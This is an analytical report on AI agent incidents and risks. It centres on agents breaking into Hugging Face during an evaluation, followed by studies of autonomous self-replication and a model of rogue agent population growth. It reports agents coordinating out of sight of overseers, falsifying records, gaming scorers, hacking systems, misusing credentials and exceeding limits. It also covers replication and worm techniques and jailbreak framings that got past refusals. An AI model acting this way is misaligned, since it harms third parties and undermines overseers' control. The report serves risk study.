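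One anonymous participant called multi-agent systems "more a catalyst of other risks than particular risk on their own". Another feared that people would come to depend on millions of interacting agents and be unable to switch them off when something went wrong. The panel did not vote on either comment.

If the first participant is right, the ranking understates how much interaction matters. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their categories overlap, but they still gave each risk a separate label. An expert who expects teams of agents to make cyberattacks worse could record that under cyberattacks and give multi-agent risks a low score.

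Vaid's results fit the idea of a catalyst, since lone agents also cheated, though much less often. The food orders fit it less well, because a single agent acting for everyone has no other agent's message to miss. The harm there was a wrong meal, but the same timing error could matter much more if the unread message were an instruction to stop a payment.

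## What do incidents with agents in use show?

The researchers built a dilemma into each of those experiments. A similar dilemma arose by accident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. The break-in is unusually well documented, with two long reports published on the same day in August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers what the agents did and why, and a technical report by OpenAI covers the security failures.

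### The break-in at Hugging Face

The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a piece of software with a known flaw. The agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a secret code called the flag. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct internet access. But all the agents could reach the same internal store of software packages, so that they could install ordinary programs.

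Agents had been misusing this store for two months. On 12 May, an agent in training needed a file it couldn't reach and left a note in the store asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May, agents had used the store to get onto the internet, and an internal team noticed around then. On 27 June, an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using the store as a message board, but the staff on call advised there was no need to stop it. On 4 July, the agents' traffic crashed the store, and responders found that agents had gained administrator rights over it. OpenAI replaced the store with a fresh copy, restricted what agents could do with it, and resumed testing on 7 July.

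The new tests launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough budget to run for days. Late on 8 July, one agent concluded that its task was impossible and used the new store to ask for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without using the intended flaw. They could have passed by submitting it. However, they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they expected a scorer to read the record of their actions and fail any agent that had obtained the flag without using that flaw. OpenAI was not running any such check, but the agents spent most of the next four days trying to fool it.

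The agents divided up this work. Some tried to replace the target software with an easier version, some tried to falsify their records, and others tried to find out how the scoring worked. While it was active, one agent with a large budget sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Agents whose budgets had nearly run out gave up their own tasks to run risky experiments for the others.

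On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed on the public internet, and posted them to the board. The next morning the same agent got Hugging Face's servers to disclose private data, and by the afternoon another was running its own commands on them. About 700 agents took part in the attack, including over 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand. OpenAI reports that agents ran commands on 41 production workers (the programs that process Hugging Face's datasets), gained administrator-level access to connected systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

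Many of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether its data was safe. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents only on 20 July, while investigating an alert about an attack on its systems.

### Why did the agents attack?

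METR used an AI model to classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 were interested in solutions or records of other attempts. Only 21 mentioned helping the other agents. The scorer was the main motive for about 60 agents and solutions for about 30. OpenAI's report describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. The agents could already calculate their flags, which fits METR's reading better, but the two motives overlapped, and METR did not have time to check the classifications closely.

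Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One explained why it carried on, writing "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This resembles Vaid's experiments, in which agents copied a cheat once they saw that it had been accepted. One agent, however, refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset because it considered this social engineering (manipulating people). In about 1,300 transcripts, METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none of them did so.

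### What the investigators could not settle

METR's investigators, two of its own staff and one person from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. Most of the transcripts were too long for people to read, so the investigators gave much of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reviewing. The investigators saw no sign that the reviewing agents had lied, but could not rule it out. The investigators also could not run experiments on the main model, because OpenAI had blocked access to it.

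The investigators do not know why so many agents stopped at once on 12 July, or whether those agents would otherwise have reached their goal. At least 96 transcripts contained actions that agents had falsified. All the examples the investigators found were small, obvious tests of the technique, but they might have missed more skilful falsification.

Other questions were outside the agreed scope, including whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced this behaviour. OpenAI chose the dates and could remove non-public information, although METR says that nothing important to the conclusions was removed without disclosure. METR also admits that it considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outside investigators.

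OpenAI's report partly answers the question about training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original program was stored, copied the program and received a reward. OpenAI found that cheating and probing of this kind became more common over the training runs that contributed to the attack.

### Numbers, capability or weak isolation?

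The store did not isolate its users, so an agent that installed a package could see traces of what others were doing. Giving each agent its own store would have prevented them from using it as a message board. OpenAI had also left out the safeguards it uses in its products, in order to measure the models' full abilities. It later ran the test with its production instructions and software and found that they could reduce attempts to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. This preliminary result suggests that the same model can be far more or less dangerous depending on the instructions and software used with it. OpenAI has since added monitoring that evaluates an agent's whole sequence of actions, which Stephen Casper of Harvard told Scientific American should be standard.

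Capability also mattered, because weaker agents could not have exploited these openings. The agents found previously unknown flaws in the store's software, and they had a new message board within two days of OpenAI's repairs. Isolation that works for one model may therefore fail for a more capable one.

Persistence may have mattered as much as skill. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. The two models are similar in scale, but OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The 95% share also depends on how many agents of each kind OpenAI launched, so it does not prove that the research model's agents were more likely to join. The tasks that agents discussed on the board are better evidence, because 93% of them were among the 198 tasks, out of 898, that no model had ever solved.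 An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents allowed more reasoning were also more likely to take part.

Running more agents increased the chance that one of them would find an opening. If one agent in 10,000 would start a message board, the chance that at least one does so is about 1% among 100 agents and 86% among 20,000. Once the board existed, having more agents also helped because they could pool what they learned. For example, an agent shuts down when it submits its answer, so it can't use anything it learns about the scoring that follows. Agents on the board solved this by leaving behind programs that reported to the others. METR believes that a lone agent could not have achieved some of these things, even with a very long running time.

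On this evidence, the attack required both weak isolation and a capable, persistent model, and the number of agents made it larger and faster. If the sandboxes had held, tens of thousands of agents would have worked separately, and many would have failed because their tasks were impossible. The case is poor evidence about public deployment because none of these agents was working for a customer, but it does show that any measure of exposure should include a developer's own tests.

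### Other cases

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that most of them happened in May or June and that OpenAI found or disclosed them only months later. OpenAI rated two of the latest four cases critical. In one, an agent got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In the other, a model that was supposed to look up public data got into internal systems and changed them. A third agent found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and used the funds to complete a task. In its reasoning, the agent described the money as "effectively abandoned".

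In the most recent of the 19 cases, from 6 October, a model that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports about what it had found. This matters for oversight because developers increasingly rely on models to check the work of agents.

In June, an OpenAI agent also broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government did not learn of this until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". OpenAI has not named the website in the hospital-data case, so anyone counting such incidents could count one event twice or mistake two events for one.

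The UK AI Security Institute, like OpenAI, has lost control of an agent during a test. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) recounts how the agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several identities to persuade a real maintainer to approve it. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

### Is "rogue" the right word?

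Techdirt objects to the word "rogue" in headlines about these cases, calling it an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures important issues. The agents at Hugging Face were still pursuing a passing score, the goal OpenAI had set them, and training had rewarded some of the same shortcuts, whereas "rogue" suggests that a loyal agent turned against its developer. Yoshua Bengio similarly argued, in an essay that Forlini quotes, that when the scoring program misses a cheat, the cheat is rewarded and becomes more likely next time.

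The agents exceeded their instructions, which limited them to a particular flaw in a particular target, so it would be equally misleading to say that they only did what they were told. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, told Scientific American that breaking into another firm's systems was clearly not an acceptable way to finish the task. The objection to calling the agents "rogue" is sound as a point about causes, because it directs attention to rewards, impossible tasks and shared infrastructure, which developers can change. But the events are no less serious, since Hugging Face suffered the same intrusion whatever the agents' motives were.

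### Why counting incidents does not settle the question

A rising number of reported incidents could mean that agents are becoming more dangerous, that people are using them more, or that more incidents become public. These factors multiply:

reported incidents = exposure × incident rate × share that becomes public

Suppose agents do four times as much work as before, and the share of incidents that becomes public rises from 10% to 20%. Reports will then rise eightfold even if the number of incidents per task stays the same. If reports only double, incidents per task have fallen by three quarters.

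Counting cases by publication date can also give a false trend. OpenAI released six reports in mid-September and four more in mid-October, so a chart by publication date would show many cases in autumn. A chart by date of occurrence would show a peak in May and June and then a decline. That decline might not be real either, since OpenAI took months to find some of the June cases and may not yet have found later ones.

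Developers also decide what to disclose. OpenAI's agents made over 15,000 edits to a German-language coding wiki, which they used as another message board. The company did not disclose this until outside researchers published it. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* (2026) reports the company's explanation that the case was "similar to the ones we'd shared". Leaving out similar cases may be a reasonable way to choose examples, but it makes a count meaningless, because a count should include repeated incidents. OpenAI has since adopted a voluntary disclosure framework that, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*, covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems. Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026)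 that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover these events.

A careful developer can look dangerous because it discloses more incidents than others do. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from public sources, with 21 from Anthropic's system cards (the reports it publishes with new models) and three from an OpenAI blog post. This gap more likely reflects how many incidents Anthropic had described in detail than how safe its agents are. The absence of other developers from these cases doesn't show that their agents are safe.

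Definitions also cause problems. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news about AI incidents and hazards, where a hazard is something that could plausibly lead to harm. One entry, *US Lawmakers Propose Ban and Criminal Penalties for Superintelligent AI Development*, is about the announcement of a bill. The monitor classified it as an "AI Hazard" and gave the type of harm as "Physical (death)", even though the bill is intended to reduce a danger. According to the monitor's AI-written explanation, the news reports no actual harm.

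The same monitor has separate entries for the break-in, OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), and for the closure of a safety team, OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). One event can lead to several entries as politicians and companies respond to it. The entry on the break-in lists the cloud provider Modal among the companies breached, but according to OpenAI's later report, the agents got into an application run by one of Modal's customers and Modal's own platform was intact. Anyone using the monitor as evidence of growing harm would have to remove the hazards, merge the duplicates and check the remaining entries against better sources.

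*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends what incident reports should include and what records developers should keep for investigators. Better reports would make it easier to establish what caused an incident, but calculating an incident rate would also require developers to publish how much work their agents had done.

### Rates with a denominator

The largest such measurement comes from OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents. According to AINews, a monitor running on GPT-5.4 reviewed tens of millions of these agents' runs. The most common kinds of misbehaviour included deception, hiding uncertainty and getting around restrictions, and each affected less than 1% of traffic. The monitor found no sabotage or scheming in real use. It caught every incident that employees had reported and others they had missed.

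A rate of "less than 1%" means that one kind of misbehaviour is unlikely in any single run, but at just under 1%, 10 million runs would still produce nearly 100,000 cases. Some of these might be harmless or false alarms. OpenAI's customer guidance, *Misalignment monitoring*, says that a flag means only that someone should review the agent's actions, and that monitoring can also miss problems. Catching everything that employees reported is weak evidence that a monitor misses little, because employees and the monitor would both miss a well-hidden incident. The monitoring also did not yet cover all of OpenAI's training and evaluation runs, where the Hugging Face attack began, though OpenAI has since extended it to them.

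The UK AI Security Institute found higher rates in its tests. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, Claude Mythos Preview tried to cheat in 7.8% of the institute's tests and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%. These figures do not contradict OpenAI's, because the two organisations counted different behaviour and a difficult test with a clear pass mark gives an agent more reason to cheat than an ordinary request to fix some code.

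Anthropic's study of nearly a million tool calls, described earlier, also has a clear denominator, but it measured how many actions appeared irreversible rather than how many did harm. None of these figures gives the number of harmful events per task when customers use agents, which is needed to calculate the hazard rate.

### Can a safer model offset wider use?

Even without that number, a comparison of two models on the same test can show how much extra use an improvement would offset. Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and recorded how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the rate fell from 39% of scenarios for Claude Mythos 5 to 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. If the harm per event stays the same, exposure would have to grow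 by a factor of

39 / 3.1 ≈ 12.6

to cancel the improvement. If use doubled every three months, that would take about 11 months. If it quadrupled every three months, as the number of OpenAI's weekly agent users did between July and October 2026, it would take less than six.

However, the test rates can't be read as rates in real use, because every test scenario gives the agent an opportunity to misuse a credential and most ordinary tasks don't. Suppose one real task in 1,000 puts an outside credential within the agent's reach. If the agents behave as they did in the test, the old model would misuse credentials in 39 of every 100,000 tasks and the new one in about 3. The ratio between the models is the same as in the test, but only if customers use both in the same way. If they trust the new model enough to give it wider access, so that one task in 100 offers an opportunity, its rate rises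 to 31 per 100,000 and most of the improvement disappears.

The comparison also assumes that the new model behaves the same whether or not it appears to recognise a test. Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the model recognised the test in 90% of scenarios and never broke out in those. It would then have broken out in 31% of the remaining scenarios. If Mythos 5 had never recognised the test, the real improvement would be from 39% to 31%, and exposure would have to grow by only about a quarter to cancel it.

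## Can agents copy themselves and keep the copies running?

The agents in these incidents ran on computers or through accounts that somebody could shut down. An agent that set up working copies of itself on other people's machines would have no single off-switch. Exposure would then depend on how many copies agents make, as well as how many agents people start.

### What replication requires

To replicate, an agent needs a copy of a model's weights (its trained parameters, stored in large files). It also needs a computer with enough memory and processing power to run the model, and either money to rent one or another way to get access. It has to install the software that runs the model and connects it to tools. The copies then have to keep running when cloud companies, security staff or the police try to shut them down.

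An agent built on a closed model such as GPT-6.2 Astra normally can't copy the model's weights, because they stay on the developer's servers. It could still copy its instructions and notes to another computer and connect them to the same model through the developer's paid service. But the copy would stop working as soon as the developer closed the account.

People use the word "self-replication" for several achievements, some of them much harder than others.

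| What the agent does | Example | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Copies files | It saves a model's weights to another disk | Access to the weights, and storage space |
| Starts another instance | It runs a second copy on its owner's server | Spare computing power and a working installation |
| Spreads without permission | It runs a copy on a stranger's server | A way into the server as well |
| Lasts independently | Its copies find their own computing power and replace any that people shut down | A steady supply of computing power, and ways to survive shutdown |

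*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "rogue replication" to describe a self-sustaining population of agents that keeps running after its original task ends, without anyone's authorisation. Most experiments have tested something easier than rogue replication.

### The first tests

Kinniment, Sato and colleagues at METR defined autonomous replication and adaptation in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023). An agent has this ability to the extent that it can make money, buy computing power, install and improve itself on new machines, and change strategy when one fails. They did not require the agent to steal its own weights, since a person might leak or steal them first.

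Kinniment and colleagues gave four agents, built on GPT-4 and an early Claude model, twelve tasks that the researchers considered easier than replicating in the real world. They told the agents what to do, supplied accounts for most tasks and overrode refusals. The agents completed only the easiest tasks, such as finding a password in a set of files. One agent had to trick a student, who had consented to the test, into revealing a login, but it researched a different person with the same name. The researchers concluded that these agents were far from replicating on their own, but that the tests could not rule this out for the next generation of models.

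A year later, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) at Fudan University reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that agents running on two open-weight models could copy themselves. The researchers told the agents to replicate on the local device. The agent running on Qwen2.5-72B left a separate working copy running in 9 of 10 trials, and the one running on Llama 3.1-70B did so in 5 of 10. Each agent started in the folder that held its own program and weights, on a machine with room for two copies and no defences to get past. In a further test, an agent copied itself just before a shutdown, after code added by the researchers detected the shutdown signal and instructed it to replicate.

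Whether this crossed a red line depends on how the line is defined. Pan and colleagues cited OpenAI's description of "self-replication with minimal human instruction" as a critical risk, and a one-sentence instruction is minimal. The team's follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), argues that earlier evaluations had tested only separate subtasks, while theirs covered the whole process. But the process ended with a second copy on a machine that the researchers had provided. The agents did not have to earn money, break into other machines or hide. The experiments showed that some models of the time could install themselves, but gave no evidence that they could stay independent for long.

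RepliBench (Black and colleagues, 2025) covers more of the requirements but tests them separately. Its 20 groups of tasks include obtaining resources and model weights, installing a model on new computers and persisting there. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, report that on 15 of the 20 groups, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. This standard is lenient, because an agent that succeeds in 7% of attempts would meet it. Real replication would also require the agent to complete many such tasks in a row.

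*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the Fudan team's 2025 study as weak evidence that models can replicate autonomously and RepliBench as weak evidence that they can't. The two results are compatible, since an agent can be good at copying itself on a prepared machine but unable to pay for one. According to the review, neither study shows agents continuing to replicate through a realistic series of obstacles.

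### Copies that nobody asked for

In these tests, people told the agents to replicate or to carry out a step towards replication. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models without that instruction. In one scenario, the agent managed an online service that ran on copies of the agent, and it had to keep response times below 50 milliseconds as demand rose. The agent was allowed to start more copies, and doing so was a normal way to complete the task, so the researchers measured whether it started more than it needed.

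Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen2.5-72B both completed the task in all ten trials. Claude Sonnet 4 started two new copies each time. Qwen2.5-72B started too many in every trial, with an average of 6.6. Zhang and colleagues conclude that over half of the models showed a pronounced tendency towards "uncontrolled self-replication". That is a strong term for these results, because the copies stayed on computers that the agent was allowed to use. A cautious engineer might also start too many servers during a surge in demand.

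In a more worrying variation on the experiment, the researchers forbade the agents to use the cluster's resources, a rule that conflicted with the task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then made no copies, and o4-mini made them in 2 trials instead of 9. But Claude Sonnet 4 still made copies in all 10 trials, and Qwen3-32B in 9. A written prohibition therefore did not reliably restrain even models that otherwise made no more copies than they needed.

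Other experiments suggest that an agent's tendency to copy itself depends heavily on its situation. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents stating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied its weights out in 35 to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. They also report that the UK AI Security Institute saw no models spontaneously try to replicate in its own evaluations, although the success rate of models told to try rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

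### Breaking in before copying

Earlier experiments gave the agent access to the machine that would run the copy. Air and colleagues instead told the agent to break into a particular server, take control of it and install a complete working copy of a model there.

| Agent's model | Model it copied | Runs that took control of the server | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 of 36 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
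| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 37 of 37 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 35 of 36 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 30 of 47 | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 28 of 48 | 16 of 48 (33%) |

These figures leave out runs in which the agent refused. Qwen3.5-122B refused 77 of 124 times, but the researchers could get around refusals by describing the task as a security competition or a safety test.

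For the Claude models, breaking in was easier than getting the copy to work. Opus 4 already took control of the server in every run, and the improvement by Opus 4.6 was almost entirely in moving and installing the model. The 81% is not strictly self-replication, because Claude can't copy its own weights. It instead installed a Qwen model that was much less likely to repeat the process.

The servers were also easy targets. Each had one common flaw, no firewall or intrusion detection, and a login for the whole machine stored where an intruder would find it. The agent had its target's address in advance. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding servers that are both vulnerable and equipped with suitable chips, but they did not test whether the agent could do this.

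In tests of whether the copies could spread further, copies of Qwen3.5-122B succeeded against a second target in 9% of runs, and copies of those copies succeeded against a third in 6%. If each had only one attempt, the chance of all three steps succeeding would be 0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06, or about one in a thousand, but a copy can keep trying. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B started on a server in Canada and spread through three prepared servers in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes, with no human help after the first prompt.

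### Worms and television boxes

A computer worm is malware that copies itself from one machine to another. Conventional worms carry a fixed set of attacks, which stop working once defenders fix the flaws they rely on. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm that uses an open-weight model to work out a different attack for each machine. The model runs on captured computers, so each further infection costs the attacker nothing.

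*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the worm was tested in 15 experiments, each lasting a week, on an isolated network of 33 machines. It spread to about 20 machines on average and produced up to seven generations of copies. It also exploited three flaws that became public after the model's training had ended, so it was not limited to attacks the model had learned in training. However, the researchers had deliberately made the network vulnerable, and fixing flaws, cancelling stolen passwords and isolating machines would still block the worm's routes.

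In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) asked whether copies could run without data-centre chips. They found that a model with 9 billion parameters could get another model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. They also split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android television boxes that cost about $55 each. According to 量子位's *Claude团队又搞事*, a Chinese account of the study, this setup ran at 0.39 tokens per second, or about 34,000 tokens (some 50 pages of text) a day.

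In a separate test, an agent had to spread through eight simulated Android devices. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model to complete every step, and that it reached all eight devices in four of five trials. According to 量子位, GLM-5.2 was installing a much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters. Small models could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them. When earlier copies left them notes, their success rate at the installation step rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% later.

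Zhou and Freeman predict that models of up to 30 billion parameters will match GLM-5.2 on this test by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at the same rate. They think small models may be able to replicate on real household devices soon after. Gregory Kurtzer, the head of the software company CIQ, wrote on X that the experiment was "engineered to succeed". He pointed out that Anthropic's software launched the agents, the prompt told them to spread, and the target machines required no login. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) also notes that the tests left out some security steps. Kurtzer is right that the experiment does not show small models spreading through real devices, which Zhou and Freeman only forecast. Their forecast goes well beyond the test, because a model that passes the test would still have to get into devices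 that require a login.

### Could the copies pay their way?

In November 2024, METR published an analysis of rogue replication. It examined how agents without an owner might earn money and obtain computing power, and found no decisive barrier to their doing so on a large scale. This is a judgement about plausibility, and something plausible can still be unlikely. An agent with an even chance of overcoming each of four independent obstacles would fail 94% of the time on a single attempt, though repeated attempts would improve its odds.

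The cost of running a copy depends mainly on the size of the model. Air and colleagues estimate that renting a chip that can run Qwen3.6-27B costs $1 to $2 an hour, so a copy would have to earn $24 to $48 a day to cover its rent, for example through freelance work or online crime. If it earned more, it could pay for further copies. *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, an essay from a French AI safety centre, treats the point at which agents can do this as the crucial threshold and warns that they could cross it suddenly.

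Copies of the most capable models would cost far more. Nolan reports that some are thought to have upwards of 5 trillion parameters. Qwen3.5-122B takes up 119 gigabytes, and at the same ratio a model with 5 trillion parameters would take up about 4,900 gigabytes. Just holding it in memory would require more than 60 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and renting them would cost roughly $150 to $245 an hour. A cloud company would also notice an order of that size much more easily. Replicating agents would therefore probably run on models well below the best available.

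### Why sceptics expect them to fail

Sceptics expect rogue agents to have far less computing power than AI companies, and Zhou and Freeman's own figures support this. According to 量子位, they calculated that a worm that captured two million devices, as many as the botnet (network of hijacked devices) Kimwolf had at its peak, could run about 133,000 copies of the 26-billion-parameter model. Together, the copies would produce only about as much output as 40 H100 chips, which would cost $100 to $160 an hour to rent at the prices Air and colleagues give. AI companies have vastly more computing power, and could use better models to find and fix flaws before rogue agents exploited them.

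This is a good argument that a rogue population won't overtake the companies, but a weaker one that it won't survive. Criminals can do harm without a data centre, and an agent running on a botnet would be hard to switch off.

Providers can also cut off access to the best models. Closing an account stops every copy that depends on it, and agents can't copy a model whose developer keeps its weights secure. But nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, can build complete cyberattacks by itself, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100% of tests. The researchers work at Anthropic, which competes with the model's developer, but an American government assessment also rated GLM-5.3's cyber capabilities highly.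 Cutting off access therefore only delays rogue agents, as it does human attackers.

Another reason for optimism is that early attempts would probably fail, giving people time to prepare. Air and colleagues' results fit this expectation, since most runs by open-weight models ended without a working copy. But a warning helps only if someone notices it and acts. OpenAI's staff had a warning two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in and did not stop the run. The main uncertainty in the French essay is whether convincing warnings will come in time for people to respond.

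Defenders would also try to stop the copies. A copy of a large model is hard to hide, because the agent has to move more than 100 gigabytes and then keep expensive chips busy. This may not stand out at companies that work with AI, though, because they do both every day. Air and colleagues estimate that each copy takes 30 to 60 minutes to make, and cite a median of 10 days for a company to detect an intrusion. In 10 days, an agent could make at least 240 attempts, one after another. A worm on household devices would spread more slowly, taking days to double, but its targets often have no security staff.

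Hardly any experiments test whether an agent can survive people's attempts to stop it. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test in which an automated process periodically shuts copies down to free up resources. This is closer to facing human opponents, but the process doesn't search for hidden copies or change its methods when copies reappear.

A population of copies might be more likely to survive if the copies differ. If they all attack in the same way, one fix stops them all, as with conventional worms. Guan and colleagues' worm varied its attacks, and the copies in Air and colleagues' experiments differed in how they moved and installed the model. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that copies that evade detection or make money more efficiently would displace the rest, so the population would become harder to remove over time. No experiment has run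 long enough to show this. The closest example is the notes that Zhou and Freeman's small models left for later copies, but these improved installation, not evasion.

The two sides disagree much less once they specify what they mean by survival. A few agents might persist for years, as some ordinary malware does, without threatening society. The French essay predicts that the number of agents will level off and that early versions will be "very dumb", but it gives a 60% probability of an irreversible, gradual loss of control if agents can also adapt fully, hide and resist shutdown. The sceptics' points about computing power and defenders are strong arguments against such a loss of control, but much weaker arguments against the survival of a small population that is hard to remove.

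### What has happened outside tests?

By early December 2026, there was no publicly confirmed case of agents copying their own model onto other people's computers and keeping the copies running without human help. 凤凰网's *Anthropic报告：小型AI模型或数月内可自我复制* (2026) reports that Anthropic knew of no fully uncontrolled replicating program in October. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, METR judged that agents inside the leading companies could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust against active efforts to shut them down.

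Agents have taken some of the steps without permission, mostly when a test went wrong. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* cites a December 2025 study by scientists linked with Alibaba, in which an experimental agent got out of its test environment and used computing power to mine cryptocurrency without approval. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Claude models got into real systems because a misunderstanding had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, so the case is better evidence of faulty isolation than of any attempt to escape.

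The lack of confirmed cases is stronger evidence against there being many running copies than against there being a few. Thousands of copies would need a lot of computing power, and someone would probably notice the bills or the traffic. A few copies on neglected servers could stay hidden for much longer, given that OpenAI took months to find some of the misbehaviour on its own computers.

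## Is there a population size above which agents would multiply on their own?

A few copies of an agent might last for years on neglected servers without multiplying. In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) conclude that whether such a population grows may depend on how many agents there already are. In their model, a small group of agents dies out, while a larger group of the same agents keeps growing.

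They count an agent as a member of the population only if it is running and can help add further members. Copying a model's weights to another disk therefore does not add a member, and an agent that directs ten subagents counts as one member. The members don't have to be copies of each other. A population can grow by running agents on stolen access keys, installing an open-weight model on a hacked computer, moving a closed model's weights to an outside server, or recruiting agents that are already running, as in the Hugging Face case.

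### Growth without cooperation

Suppose first that each agent tries to add members by itself. Let q be the chance that an attempt succeeds and κ the average number of members that a success adds. Let μ be the share of the population that drops out during the time one attempt takes, because someone shuts agents down or their money or access runs out. On average, N agents gain κqN members and lose μN, so

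change in N per attempt = N(κq − μ)

The population grows if q is above μ/κ and shrinks if q is below it. Its size makes no difference, because gains and losses are both proportional to N. With κ = 1, μ = 0.2 and q = 0.1, 100 agents gain 10 and lose 20, and 10,000 agents gain 1,000 and lose 2,000. Only more capable agents or weaker defences could make this population grow. Nagaraj and Lee's branching ratio has the same kind of threshold. In this example, an agent lasts for five attempts on average and adds 0.1 agents per attempt, so it produces only 0.5 successors on average.

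### Growth with cooperation

Now suppose that all N agents work on one shared attempt, which succeeds with probability p(N). If it succeeds, the population gains κN members:

change in N per attempt = N(κp(N) − μ)

The population grows when p(N) is above μ/κ, which Crawley and Tanaka call p_crit. This condition resembles the earlier one, except that the chance of success can now rise with N, so whether the population grows can depend on how many agents there already are.

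To work out how fast it rises, they treat the attempt as a search through a branching tree of actions. An agent might try several ways into a server, each of which leads to further choices, and only some branches end with a new agent up and running. They assume that each extra level of search rescues the same fraction of the attempts that would otherwise fail. Each level also multiplies the number of branches, so the work needed grows exponentially with depth. Finally, they assume that useful work grows in proportion to N, because agents explore different branches and share what they find. If there are two choices at every step, twice as many agents can search one level deeper. This gives

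p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref)(N/N_ref)^(−β)

Here p_ref is the success rate in a test with N_ref agents, and β is the collaboration gain. Each doubling of the population multiplies the chance of failure by 2^(−β). Setting p(N) equal to p_crit and solving for N gives the population threshold:

N_crit = N_ref × [(1 − p_ref)/(1 − p_crit)]^(1/β)

If μ is as large as κ, there is no threshold, because the population could not grow even if every attempt succeeded.

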